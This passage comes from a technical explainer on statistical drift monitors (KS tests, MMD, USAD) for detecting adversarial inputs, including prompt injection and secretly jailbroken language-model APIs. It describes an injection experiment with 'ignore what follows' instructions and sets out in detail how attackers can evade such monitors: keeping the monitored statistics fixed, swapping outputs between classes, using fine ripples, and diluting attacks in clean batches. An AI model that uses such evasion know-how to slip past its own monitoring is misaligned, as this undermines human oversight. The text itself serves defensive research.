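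The definition is very lenient. Each signal consists of 256 numbers, and the test compared the values within one signal with the values within another. With samples of that size, the threshold for D is about 0.12, so an attack can change the distribution a good deal and still pass. An attacked signal also needs to match only one other signal, in a dataset with 5,000 training signals and 500 test signals of each type. And since the test ignores the order of the values, an attacker could scramble a signal completely without affecting the result.

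Wu and colleagues applied the test only to finished attacks. But an attacker could run the same test before transmitting and discard every signal that failed, or design the attack to stay within the defender's alarm threshold, as researchers have done with malware.

A batch test might still detect altered signals that pass this check. Suppose each altered signal has a slightly higher average power than normal. Any one might look ordinary, but a KS test on the average powers of 1,000 signals could detect the shift.

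### Disguised network packets

A similar issue arises with network traffic, which computers send in small units called packets. In *Deep PackGen*, Hore, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained software agents that learned by trial and error to alter malicious packets so that classifiers would label them harmless. The agents could make only changes that kept the packets working, such as adjusting a header value or adding unused bytes copied from ordinary traffic.

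The agents succeeded 66.4% of the time on the dataset they had trained on and 39.8% on data from a different network. Hore and colleagues used a KS test to compare each successful packet with the original malicious packet. Averaged over attack types and classifiers, slightly more than 45% of the disguised packets differed significantly from their originals. Hore and colleagues call these packets out of distribution.

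The 45% is the share of disguised packets that differed from malicious ones in the test. It is not a detection rate, because a defender would compare incoming packets with harmless ones. A packet that differs from its malicious original might look more like harmless traffic, or like neither. The other 55% fooled the classifier without changing much, and they did not necessarily resemble harmless traffic.

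The size of a packet helps explain this. Hore and colleagues represented each packet by 1,525 byte values. If these values were the samples in the KS test, the threshold was a D of about 0.049, and an agent had to change at least 75 bytes to reach it. Many disguises needed far fewer changes. One of the agents' most common changes was to the time-to-live value, which limits how many steps a packet can take through the network. Changing it alters one byte, plus the two-byte checksum that depends on it.

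The results for different classifiers fit this explanation. Against a decision tree, the agent for port scans (attempts to find open entry points on a computer) succeeded 99.5% of the time, and only 0.07% of its successful packets were out of distribution. The agent for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, also had a very high success rate against most classifiers on the same data, but at least 74% of its successful packets were out of distribution.

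A batch monitor might instead compare the distribution of time-to-live values across 1,000 incoming packets with the distribution in harmless traffic. A one-byte change could then shift the distribution substantially if many packets shared it. Hore and colleagues did not try this, so their study doesn't show how often a KS monitor would detect the disguised packets.

### Has the language model changed?

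For language models, most of the evidence concerns the text a model writes. Many developers build products on a model that another company runs and may update or replace without notice. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used KS tests to detect such changes. The developer compares a sample of the model's texts with another collected later.

They computed about a dozen features for each text, including:

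- the number of words and the share of long words
- the variety of the vocabulary
- how positive or negative the wording is, according to a sentiment dictionary
- how easy the text is to read
- its perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2.

Dima and colleagues had five older OpenAI models each write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. When they compared the perplexity of texts from different models, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D was 0.18 to 0.52, far above the threshold of about 0.013. When they compared two halves of the same model's texts, the p-values ranged from 0.23 to 0.90, so there were no false alarms.

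They then mixed texts from two models, text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Each test compared two mixtures in which the share of texts from the newer model differed by a fixed number of percentage points. The table shows how often the tests detected the difference with 22,000 texts in each sample:

| Feature | 10 points | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
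|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Emotional tone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading ease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All features, with Bonferroni correction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With 11,000 texts, tests on word count detected 97% of the three-point differences and none of the two-point ones. Word count did best, which is a little surprising for such a simple feature, but the newer model wrote much longer texts. A developer who doesn't know which feature will change can test them all with little loss.

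The sudden drops to 0% are suspicious, though. For two mixtures of 22,000 texts that differed by one point, the perplexity test gave a D of 0.003. Two fresh samples from the same model would typically differ by about 0.008 by chance. The mixtures therefore probably shared most of their texts, which would remove much of the random variation. For a developer comparing fresh samples, the detection rate would probably fall more gradually, and the test would miss some three-point differences and detect some two-point ones.

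### Detecting an injected prompt from the outputs

Dima and colleagues also tried to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model receives. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions. For a second set of 3,000, they added a sentence telling the model it was the darkest and saddest model ever, and for a third, that it was the brightest and happiest. Both additions began by telling the model to ignore what followed.

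The individual reviews looked normal, but KS tests comparing the sentiment of either altered set with that of the normal set gave p-values of about 10⁻²⁵. Both additions, even the cheerful one, made the reviews more negative on average, so the test could show that something had changed but not what the attacker had intended. The experiment also had no control with a harmless extra sentence, which might have shifted the sentiment too.

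These p-values correspond to a D of about 0.14. If the injection affected all incoming reviews, the 3.7/D² rule gives an even chance of detection with roughly 190 reviews in each sample. If it affected one in ten, the developer would need about 19,000 in each. An injection that made the model leak a password in a single reply would have almost no effect on the distribution.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, studied the case where a provider secretly adds a jailbreak, an instruction meant to disable a model's safety training. The customer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the provider and, for comparison, runs an authentic copy of the model 100 times on each prompt. The customer also uses the copy to score every response by how low its words tend to rank in the copy's list of likely next words.

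Zhu and colleagues varied the share of responses that came from the altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged the KS test's power over all the shares. For hidden jailbreaks, the average was between 0.85 and 0.87. This is close to the best one could expect with 100 responses, because the KS statistic, D, must reach about 0.14 for the test to detect a difference, and D can't exceed the share of altered responses.

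The test did much worse on quantized models, which store their numbers less precisely to save money. Its average power was 0.02, 0.33 and 0.47 for three 4-bit models, and below 0.01 for the 8-bit versions. It also raised fewer false alarms than it was set to allow. On unaltered models the rate was at most 0.4%, although an α of 0.05 allowed 5%, probably because both samples used the same prompts and so differed less than independent samples would. A test that Zhu and colleagues designed to compare responses prompt by prompt detected more of the altered models in most cases.

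Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that providers can serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so an audit has to allow for some differences between an honest provider's model and the customer's copy. Their method examines the tails of the distribution of response likelihoods. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services they tested, and it used a few hundred requests to detect a provider that replaced 10% of the responses.

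Output tests can also detect changes unrelated to attacks. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) used KS tests to distinguish hallucinated answers from others by the model's uncertainty about each token (a word or part of a word). Across ten models and eight datasets, with samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens, the median D was 0.10 and 65% of the tests were significant. A rise in ordinary mistakes could therefore trigger an alarm based on such a test.

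### Tests on incoming prompts

There is much less evidence about KS tests on the prompts people send to language models, and detection rates for jailbreaks or injected prompts are hard to find. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) does report that KS tests have become the usual choice for continuous measurements in commercial software for monitoring language models. A defender could also test embeddings of the prompts, as Seldon recommends for text.

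The closest work is *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026). A safety classifier scores each text for how harmful it seems. The paper's monitor uses the KS distance to compare a window of the most recent scores with a fixed reference sample. If the classifier screens incoming prompts, this amounts to a KS test on the prompts' safety scores. A second detector applies MMD to the classifier's embeddings, because prompts can change without changing the distribution of scores.

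Alarms from such a monitor would need careful interpretation, since ordinary prompts change too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found especially large differences between time periods, user groups and regions. A product launch in a new country could trigger a false alarm, or hide an attack that began the same week.

Some detectors don't use batches. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures how far the embedding of an injected prompt lies from that of a clean version of the same prompt. This can flag a single malicious prompt, which a KS test on a batch of 1,000 would miss. But a live service doesn't normally have a clean version of each incoming prompt, so it would need something else to compare with.

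## Which changes does the test miss by construction?

Larger batches would have raised many of the detection rates reported so far, but no amount of data helps when a change leaves the KS distance D at exactly zero. Other changes leave D so small that detecting them would take an impractical amount of data, even when the two distributions differ greatly.

### Features that change only in relation to each other

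A test on one feature at a time compares only marginal distributions, which describe each feature separately and not how the features relate to each other. Suppose a model has two input features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are independent in the reference sample, but in the batch the second always equals the first. Each feature is still spread evenly over the same range, so D is 0 for both.

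The inputs have changed a great deal, though. Both features are below 0.5 in a quarter of the reference inputs but in half of the batch. A model that raises a warning whenever the two features differ would raise none on inputs like those in the batch.

A defender who expected this change could monitor a combination of the features instead:

| Monitored statistic | D | Inputs a side for about even odds |
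|---|---|---|
| Either feature alone | 0 | no number is enough |
| Sum of the two | 0.125 | 240 |
| First minus second | 0.5 | 15 |
| Size of the difference | 1 | 4 |

Random projections are weighted sums, so they can detect some changes of this kind. Checking every pair of features is harder because the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit form 306,936 pairs.

Even testing every pair of features would miss some changes. Suppose three features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the reference sample they are independent, but in the batch the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of them are still independent, so the defender can detect the change only by examining all three together.

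### Replayed sensor readings

An attacker who takes over one sensor in a network can replay its readings from an earlier day. The replayed values have the right marginal distribution but no longer fit the other sensors' readings. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, simulated this attack on networks of 25 related sensors by shuffling one sensor's readings.

Their alternative was to test conditional distributions. To check one sensor, the detector compares its values in the two samples at moments when the other sensors had similar readings. One version finds such moments directly and measures the difference with the KS distance. Another fits a multivariate normal distribution to each sample and compares the slopes of the two log densities.

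The table shows how often each method both raised an alarm and identified the right sensor. Mutual information measures how much the other sensors reveal about the attacked one, and is zero when they reveal nothing.

| Mutual information | KS test on each sensor alone | KS distance on conditional distributions | Fitted bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 86% |
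| 0.05 | 0% | 52% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 36% | 13% |

The KS distance works reasonably well here when it compares conditional distributions, so the failure in the second column comes from testing each sensor alone. About half of the alarms from the method in the last row were false or named the wrong sensor, so its 36% is less impressive than it looks.

These results assume that the attacker cannot see the other sensors and copy their patterns. Real data also change over time, which can hide an attack. When Kulinski and colleagues shuffled the time order of household energy data, the version with fitted bell curves detected 96% of attacks. It detected only 9% when they kept the order intact and used a threshold that allowed for natural changes.

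### Labels that swap places

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* examined the same weakness in synthetic data streams. Each test received the features together with a class label. The features were meant to keep the same distribution while the rule connecting them to the label changed three times.

The tests compared the first half of each stream with the second. In two families of streams, SINE and MIXED, KS tests on each column with a Bonferroni correction detected none of the changes. Tests that combined the columns, including MMD and KS tests on random projections, detected all of them.

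The 0% and 100% are weaker evidence than they seem because of how the streams were built. According to *CURIE* (2020), which used the same collection of streams, MIXED alternates between two labelling rules. Each half therefore contains both rules in equal amounts, so an alarm about a difference between the halves would be false. Each half of a SINE stream combines a rule with its reversal, so its labels should be nearly unrelated to its features.

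A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing the 5,000 rows before each point in the stream with the 5,000 after it. On MIXED, MMD detected every change of rule. The column-by-column KS tests detected none on MIXED or SINE. The Trendyol team caution that the multivariate tests might have detected the change from the label column alone. That is unlikely on MIXED, because its two classes are equally common under both rules.

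*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) also lists feature-by-feature KS tests among the detectors that an attacker can evade by changing only correlations. Most of the paper is about changes hidden by their timing.

### Inputs that change while the statistic stays the same

Reducing an image to a few numbers creates a similar gap. Suppose a defender monitors 32 random projections of a CIFAR-10 image. Keeping all 32 projections fixed imposes 32 linear equations on the image's 3,072 pixel values, which leaves at least 3,040 independent ways to change the image without affecting any of the tests.

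These leave plenty of room for an attack. An attacker could compute the gradient of the classifier's loss and remove the part that would alter the 32 sums. The projections' weights don't depend on the classifier, so on average that part makes up 32/3,072, or about 1%, of the gradient's squared length. Changing the input along the rest of the gradient would be almost as harmful, and D would be 0 for every projection as long as the pixels stay within their allowed range.

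Softmax outputs are harder to leave unchanged, because an attack has to alter an image's outputs to change its predicted label. But the test uses the distribution of outputs across a batch, which can stay the same when individual outputs change. Suppose a batch of 1,000 digits contains 100 threes and 100 eights, and an attacker alters the images so that the threes get the outputs the eights would have had, and vice versa. All ten output distributions are unchanged, although 200 predictions have changed and nearly all of them are now wrong. A multivariate test on the outputs would also miss this attack, because the batch contains the same 1,000 sets of outputs in a different order.

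Detectors that rely on deep embeddings have this weakness too. Hinder and colleagues point out that an attacker can use ordinary adversarial examples against them.

Deliberately constructed shifts like these are the reason Rabanser and colleagues did not offer their pipeline as a defence against worst-case attacks.

### A small D can hide a large difference

D may barely increase even when the monitored statistic changes. D is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability that a value is at or below some t. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any set of values. Jacobs and Phillips (2025), in *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, describe both as members of one family of distances, which differ only in the sets they compare. Total variation compares every set that D does, so it is always at least as large.

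The total variation can be much larger. Suppose the reference values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the incoming values are spread evenly over only every other interval of width 0.01 (0 to 0.01, 0.02 to 0.03, and so on). Half of the reference values lie in the gaps, but none of the incoming ones do, so the total variation is 0.5.

D is only 0.01. At t = 0.01, the incoming distribution function is 0.02 and the reference function is 0.01. The two are equal again at t = 0.02, and the pattern repeats. By the 3.7/D² rule, a KS test needs about 37,000 values in each sample for a 50% chance of detecting the change.

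A defender who knew where the gaps were could count the values in them. With ten values in each sample, about five reference values and no incoming values would lie in the gaps. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that result.

Rounding can produce such a pattern. Suppose a pixel's brightness is spread evenly over 256 levels and someone rounds every odd level down to the even level below it. Total variation is again 0.5, but D is 1/256, and the KS test would need about 240,000 images in each sample to detect the change. A change of one brightness level is almost undetectable here because the values are spread out, whereas it gave a D of 0.8 in the earlier example, where the pixel was black in most images.

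How far total variation can exceed D depends on how often the two probability densities cross:

1. Let H(t) = F(t) − G(t), where F is the reference distribution function and G the incoming one. H starts and ends at 0 and always stays between −D and D.
2. H rises where reference values are more common and falls where incoming values are. Total variation is half of all this up-and-down movement.
3. If the densities cross k times, H changes direction k times. Its total movement is then at most 2kD, so total variation is at most kD.

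If an attack lowers a classifier's confidences, the densities may cross only once or twice, in which case D is at least half the total variation. In the example with the gaps, they cross 99 times. The KS test can therefore miss a large difference only if the densities cross many times, which is unlikely without rounding or deliberate design.

### What "detects any difference" means

With enough data, the KS test can detect any fixed change in the distribution of the monitored statistic. Such a change makes D a fixed number above zero, and the threshold eventually falls below that number as the samples grow.

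The test misses changes that affect only how features relate to each other, and changes that leave the distribution of the monitored statistic the same. The true D is exactly zero in these cases, so a larger batch does not raise the detection rate above the usual false-alarm rate.

It also assumes that the change stays the same while the defender collects more data, but an opponent can choose the change after the defender has settled on a batch size. If the defender collects 37,000 inputs to detect gaps 0.01 wide, the opponent can make the gaps 0.001 wide, and the defender then needs 3.7 million inputs. For every batch size, some change has a total variation distance of 0.5 from clean data but triggers hardly more alarms than clean data does.

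### Every test favours some changes over others

A goodness-of-fit test, such as the one-sample KS test, checks whether data come from a particular distribution. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that all such tests have a similar limitation.

Rescaling the monitored statistic can spread its reference values evenly between 0 and 1. A small change then turns this flat density into 1 + h(u), where h is positive at values u that become more common and negative at values that become rarer. The change's direction is the shape of h, and its size is the square root of the average of h². Two directions are orthogonal if the product of their h functions averages to zero. For example, moving values from low to high is orthogonal to moving them from the middle to both ends.

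Now give every change the size K/√n, where n is the number of values tested. At this size, the power of the best test for any one direction stays about the same as n grows. Janssen showed that for any test with a false alarm rate of α, and any set of mutually orthogonal directions,

Σ (power in direction i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

The right-hand side does not depend on the test, the sample size or the number of directions. In effect, the test has a fixed amount of power to divide among the directions.

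With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the budget is about 2.55. A two-sided test designed for one direction would detect a change of this size about 52% of the time. Each orthogonal direction in which a general test has at least 50% power uses at least (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.2, of the budget, so there can be at most 12 such directions. In all but a limited number of the infinitely many others, the test's power is close to the false alarm rate.

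The KS test does not divide its budget evenly. Janssen describes it as most sensitive, roughly speaking, to changes in the median, with one direction dominating all the rest. We can see the effect by adding a ripple to the flat density:

1 + 0.5 · √2 · cos(πku)

A larger k makes the ripple finer without changing its size, but it reduces D, which is about 0.225/k. A test designed for a particular ripple could instead compare the average of √2 · cos(πku) in the two samples.

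| Ripple (k) | D | KS test, inputs a side for about even odds | Test designed for this ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 73 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.0225 | 7,300 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.00225 | 730,000 | 31 |

Janssen advises statisticians to learn which changes their tests favour and choose a test that suits the changes they expect. This works well for a fault such as a failing camera, but an opponent can study the test and choose a change it does not favour. Running several tests together does not help, because the combination is itself a test and is subject to the same limit. In *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen also found that even the best possible average power over many directions of change is nearly flat compared with the power of a test designed for a single direction.

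The theorem applies to changes that shrink as the sample grows, though, and a test may still detect larger ones in many directions. An attacker also can't choose just any direction, because the altered inputs have to fool the model. If every effective attack lowers the classifier's confidence, for example, a KS test on confidence will do well despite the theorem.

### Multivariate versions of the test

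One possible reply is to extend the KS test to several features at once. Jacobs and Phillips favour a version that goes back to a 1969 proposal by the statistician Peter Bickel. It considers every possible set of upper limits, one for each feature, and finds the share of each sample that is within all the limits. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two samples' shares. With two features, each set of limits defines the region below and to the left of a point.

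The multivariate KS distance, D, detects changes in how the features relate. In the example where two independent features become identical, the share of points with both values at or below 0.5 rises from a quarter to a half, so D is 0.25. Jacobs and Phillips note that D is zero only when the two joint distributions are the same. Like the ordinary KS distance, it does not depend on the features' units, which helps when one feature is a temperature and another a pressure.

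The main drawback is the amount of computation. With n inputs in each sample and d features, there can be (2n)^d regions to check. For 1,000 inputs per sample, that is 4 million regions with two features and about 10³³ with the ten softmax outputs of a digit classifier.

Jacobs and Phillips found much faster approximations for two, three and four features. With two features and about a million points in each sample, their approximation took 0.2 seconds, while checking every region took 4.2 hours. The methods for three and four features are harder to program. They also showed that a similarly fast method for more than four features would contradict a widely held conjecture in computer science, so such a method probably does not exist.

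Setting the alarm threshold is also harder. Jacobs and Phillips give a threshold that guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate, but it is very conservative. With two features, 1,000 inputs in each sample and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.30, so the test would usually miss even a change from independent to identical features. A permutation test should allow a much lower threshold, but it requires recomputing D for perhaps 100 shuffles of the data.

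In 1987, Giovanni Fasano and Alberto Franceschini introduced a popular shortcut that checks only regions whose corner is a data point. *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2021) presents faster ways to calculate the resulting distance. However, Jacobs and Phillips constructed examples with two features in which adding a single point doubles this distance. An attacker might be able to exploit this instability, and a defender could get very different results from two similar batches.

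A defender could reduce each image to four numbers and run a multivariate test on those, but many different images would again give the same four numbers.

Fine patterns are even harder to detect with two features than with one. Suppose the reference inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, while the batch is spread evenly over only the black squares of a chequerboard whose squares are 0.01 wide. Total variation is 0.5, but each feature's marginal distribution is unchanged, and the multivariate D is only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Even by the 3.7/D² rule, which underestimates the sample size needed for two features, the defender would need about 370 million inputs in each sample.

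## Do other two-sample tests detect more?

Some two-sample tests detect more than the KS test, at times by a wide margin. In one experiment, a recent test designed for adversarial examples detected essentially every batch of ten attacked images. But it uses richer measurements than a typical KS monitor does, and its designers did not run a KS test on the same measurements, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the test itself.

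The attackers here again ignore the detector.

### Other tests on a single number

The KS distance D depends only on the widest gap between the two samples' staircases. Several older tests use the same staircases in other ways:

| Test | What it computes | What it detects sooner than the KS test |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | The average squared gap | Moderate gaps over a wide range of values |
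| Anderson–Darling | The average squared gap, after dividing each one by H(1 − H) | Gaps in the tails |
| Kuiper | The largest gap in one direction plus the largest in the other | Changes in spread |
| Berk–Jones | The smallest p-value from comparing the two samples' counts at each value | Rare but extreme values |

H is the share of the values in both samples combined that are at or below a given point. Dividing by H(1 − H) gives more weight to the tails, where gaps due to chance are small.

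In the earlier example, 1% of 1,000 reference confidences were below 0.3, compared with 5% of 1,000 incoming ones. If the two samples have the same shape on either side of 0.3, the Anderson–Darling test detects the difference at the 5% significance level, but the KS and Cramér–von Mises tests do not. The Anderson–Darling statistic is about 2.56, just above its threshold of 2.49. The KS distance is 0.04, below its threshold of 0.061, and the Cramér–von Mises statistic is about 0.27, well below its threshold of 0.46.

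Berk–Jones detects the difference most clearly. The comparison of counts below 0.3 has a p-value of about 2 in 10 million, which would still be only about 0.0004 after a Bonferroni correction for checking all 2,000 values.

Kuiper's test helps when an attack widens the distribution. If the values follow a bell curve and their standard deviation rises by 50%, the cumulative distributions differ by 0.097 in one direction below the centre and by 0.097 in the opposite direction above it. Kuiper's test adds these two gaps. Its threshold is about 1.29 times the KS threshold, so it needs about 160 inputs a side for an even chance of detecting the change, instead of 390. When the whole distribution moves one way, the second gap adds little, and the higher threshold means Kuiper's test can need up to 1.65 times as much data as the KS test.

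All four tests take little compute, since most of the work is sorting the values. But Janssen's limit on power also applies to them, so they gain power against some changes only by losing it against others. Like the KS test, they miss changes in how features relate to each other. A defender needs a test that compares whole inputs to detect those changes.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed the best-known test of this kind, which is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the incoming and reference inputs come from the same distribution, an incoming input should on average be as similar to the reference inputs as the reference inputs are to each other. MMD measures how far the two samples depart from this.

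The first step is to choose a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. The score is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls, and a common choice is the median distance between pairs of inputs.

The second step is to average the scores over pairs of different inputs:

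MMD² = (average within the reference sample) + (average within the batch) − 2 × (average between the two)

With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

In the earlier example, the reference confidences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the batch confidences are 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5. The median distance between pairs is 0.3. The average similarity is 0.36 within the reference sample, 0.64 within the batch and 0.41 between the two, which gives an MMD² of about 0.18.

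The third step is a permutation test. The defender pools the ten values, divides them into two groups of five in every possible way, and computes MMD² each time. Of the 252 divisions, 42 give an MMD² at least as large as the original, so the p-value is 42/252, or 0.17. The KS test gave 0.36. Neither test raises an alarm at α = 0.05. Larger samples have too many divisions to try, so the defender uses a random selection of perhaps 100 or 1,000.

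The calculation is the same when each input is a whole image, because the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. MMD therefore gives a single p-value for the joint distribution, without a Bonferroni correction.

Distances between raw images are a poor way to detect adversarial changes. If pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the Euclidean distance between two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs is about 20. An attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 moves a photograph by only about 1.7, which typically changes its similarity to other photographs by less than 1%.

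### The classifier two-sample test

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it succeeds on inputs it has not seen before, the samples must differ. Rabanser and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every incoming input 1.
2. Split each sample in half, and train a classifier on the first halves to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves.
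4. Use a binomial test to check whether the accuracy differs from the 50% expected from guessing.

With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the classifier is trained on 500 from each and tested on the remaining 1,000. At α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm if accuracy reaches about 53%.

The best possible accuracy for a classifier that tells the two samples apart is ½ + ½ × TV, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. If only one incoming input in ten is adversarial, TV is at most 0.1, so even the best possible classifier can't exceed 55% accuracy. A classifier trained in practice would have only about 50 adversarial examples to learn from, mixed with 450 ordinary inputs that carry the same label.

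The trained classifier can also help after an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues suggest showing an operator the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the batch. If the operator labels them and finds that the main model got many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. The method still isn't a reliable test of single inputs.

### The first results with MMD

Grosse and colleagues tried MMD on adversarial examples in 2017, applying a Gaussian kernel to the raw inputs. They repeated each test on 200 random pairs of samples and counted an attack as confidently detected at a given sample size only if all 200 tests raised an alarm. About 5% of tests on clean data gave false alarms, as intended.

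The table shows their results for MNIST digits. The distances come from samples of 1,000 images, and the last column gives the number of adversarial examples needed for confident detection:

| Attack | MMD from the training data | Adversarial examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean test digits) | 0.105 | |
| FGSM on a neural network, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 50 |
| Saliency-map attack on a neural network | 0.140 | 100 |
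| Attack on a linear support vector machine | 0.524 | 10 |
| Attack on a decision tree | 0.100 | more than 500 |

The saliency-map attack changes only the pixels that most affect the model's answer, about 20 on average. The decision-tree attack usually changes just one pixel, which had no visible effect on the MMD. On two other datasets, Android malware and blood samples, 50 adversarial examples were enough to detect every attack tested.

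These are impressive results for such small batches, but every incoming input was adversarial, and the FGSM perturbation was large. Harmless changes, such as blurring the digits (an MMD of 1.02), could also produce a bigger distance than any of the attacks.

Grosse and colleagues also ran the test on each class separately, which often reduced the number of examples needed. But a defender knows only an input's predicted class, not its true class. When the researchers grouped the inputs by predicted class, they still needed 100 examples to detect the saliency-map attack on MNIST.

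A KS test on each pixel might have done better than MMD against the decision-tree attack. A decision tree relies on a limited number of pixels, so the attack may change the same few repeatedly. Suppose it brightened one normally black pixel in a fifth of the images. D would be 0.2 for that pixel, and about 260 images in each sample would give a 50% chance of an alarm after correcting for 784 tests. MMD combines all the pixels into one distance, so it can easily miss a change to a single pixel.

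### Moving the test inside the network

When Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test on CIFAR-10, it usually failed to detect attacks. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and identified three causes.

First, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels measures the similarity of two images poorly. Second, earlier users had not tuned the bandwidth to the data. Third, adversarial examples may not be independent, for example when an attacker makes several versions of the same photograph. Tests that assume independence can then raise too many false alarms.

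Their version, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), compares images by the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer, where they found the largest difference between clean and attacked images. The kernel multiplies a similarity based on these features by one based on the raw image. SAMMD chooses the kernel's three parameters, two bandwidths and a weight, to make the estimated MMD² as large as possible relative to its standard deviation, which approximately maximises the test's power. It calculates p-values with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence between inputs.

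Gao and colleagues tried six attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with perturbations of up to 20/255 and batches of 500 images. SAMMD detected more attacked batches than the other tests they compared, including MMD on raw pixels and classifier two-sample tests. It also worked when its features came from a network other than the one under attack.

Much of the improvement came from the features. SAMMD still had more power than the pixel-based MMD tests when they all used the same wild bootstrap.

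They did not include a KS test, which their review of earlier work misleadingly describes as requiring strong assumptions about the distributions.

### Measuring spread and instability

Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) found that attacked batches could have a very different spread of features from clean ones while the MMD values of the two largely overlapped. Their method, USAD, therefore combines two other statistics, both computed from the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer.

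Variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the two samples. With a Gaussian kernel, a sample's spread V is 1 minus the average similarity between different inputs in that sample, and VD is the squared difference between the two values of V. In the example with five confidences in each sample, V is 0.64 for the reference sample and 0.36 for the batch.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how unstable the features are, which can indicate a nearby decision boundary. It makes 200 copies of each image, each with slight random noise, and computes the covariance matrix of the features across those copies. It then computes an MMD between the two samples' matrices.

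USAD combines VD and PCD into one number, accounting for their correlation on clean data, and gets a p-value from a permutation test. The table shows how often each method detected batches in which projected gradient descent (PGD) had altered every image by up to 4/255. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. MMD-DUAL is a recent test that combines several kernels.

| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
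|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for SAMMD are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 56% instead of 83% for what appears to be the same experiment with 50 images. USAD is well ahead with either figure.

USAD's lead also held on other networks, although its detection rates varied. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, USAD detected every batch of 50 under all five attacks, even at 1/255. With a ResNet-50, it detected 14% to 75% of batches at 1/255, depending on the attack, and at least 97% at 4/255.

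On the vision transformer, VD alone detected only 64% of batches that FGSM had altered by 8/255, while PCD detected all of them. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has a reason to combine the two. But adding more statistics can reduce detection. When Zhou and colleagues included MMD as a third, detection at 1/255 on CIFAR-10 fell from 77% to 61%, which fits Janssen's limit on power.

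### Mixed batches are still difficult

An attacker can make an attack harder for any of these tests to detect by mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues show that VD and PCD, like the KS test, need roughly four times as much data when the adversarial share is halved. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 4/255, when one image in five was adversarial, USAD detected 35% of batches of 50. VD alone did better, with 78%.

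They also tested smaller shares, using a stronger PGD attack (8/255) and only 100 reference images:

| Adversarial share | Method | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | USAD | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 10% | MMD-DUAL | 19% | 38% | 58% |
| 5% | USAD | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 5% | MMD-DUAL | 6% | 14% | 6% |
| 2% | USAD | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 2% | MMD-DUAL | 7% | 3% | 3% |

USAD's result at a 10% adversarial share is better than a single KS test could achieve with the same amount of data. With 100 reference images and a batch of 1,000, the KS threshold is 0.142. D can't exceed the adversarial share of 0.1, so the test would miss most such batches, whatever statistic it monitored. VD doesn't have this limit because it compares averages. If the average similarity barely varies between clean batches, VD can detect even a small change.

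At a 2% share, though, USAD raised an alarm on only about one batch in ten. Larger batches would not have helped much, because there were only 100 reference images, which limited the test's precision. More reference images should help, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

### What the extra power costs

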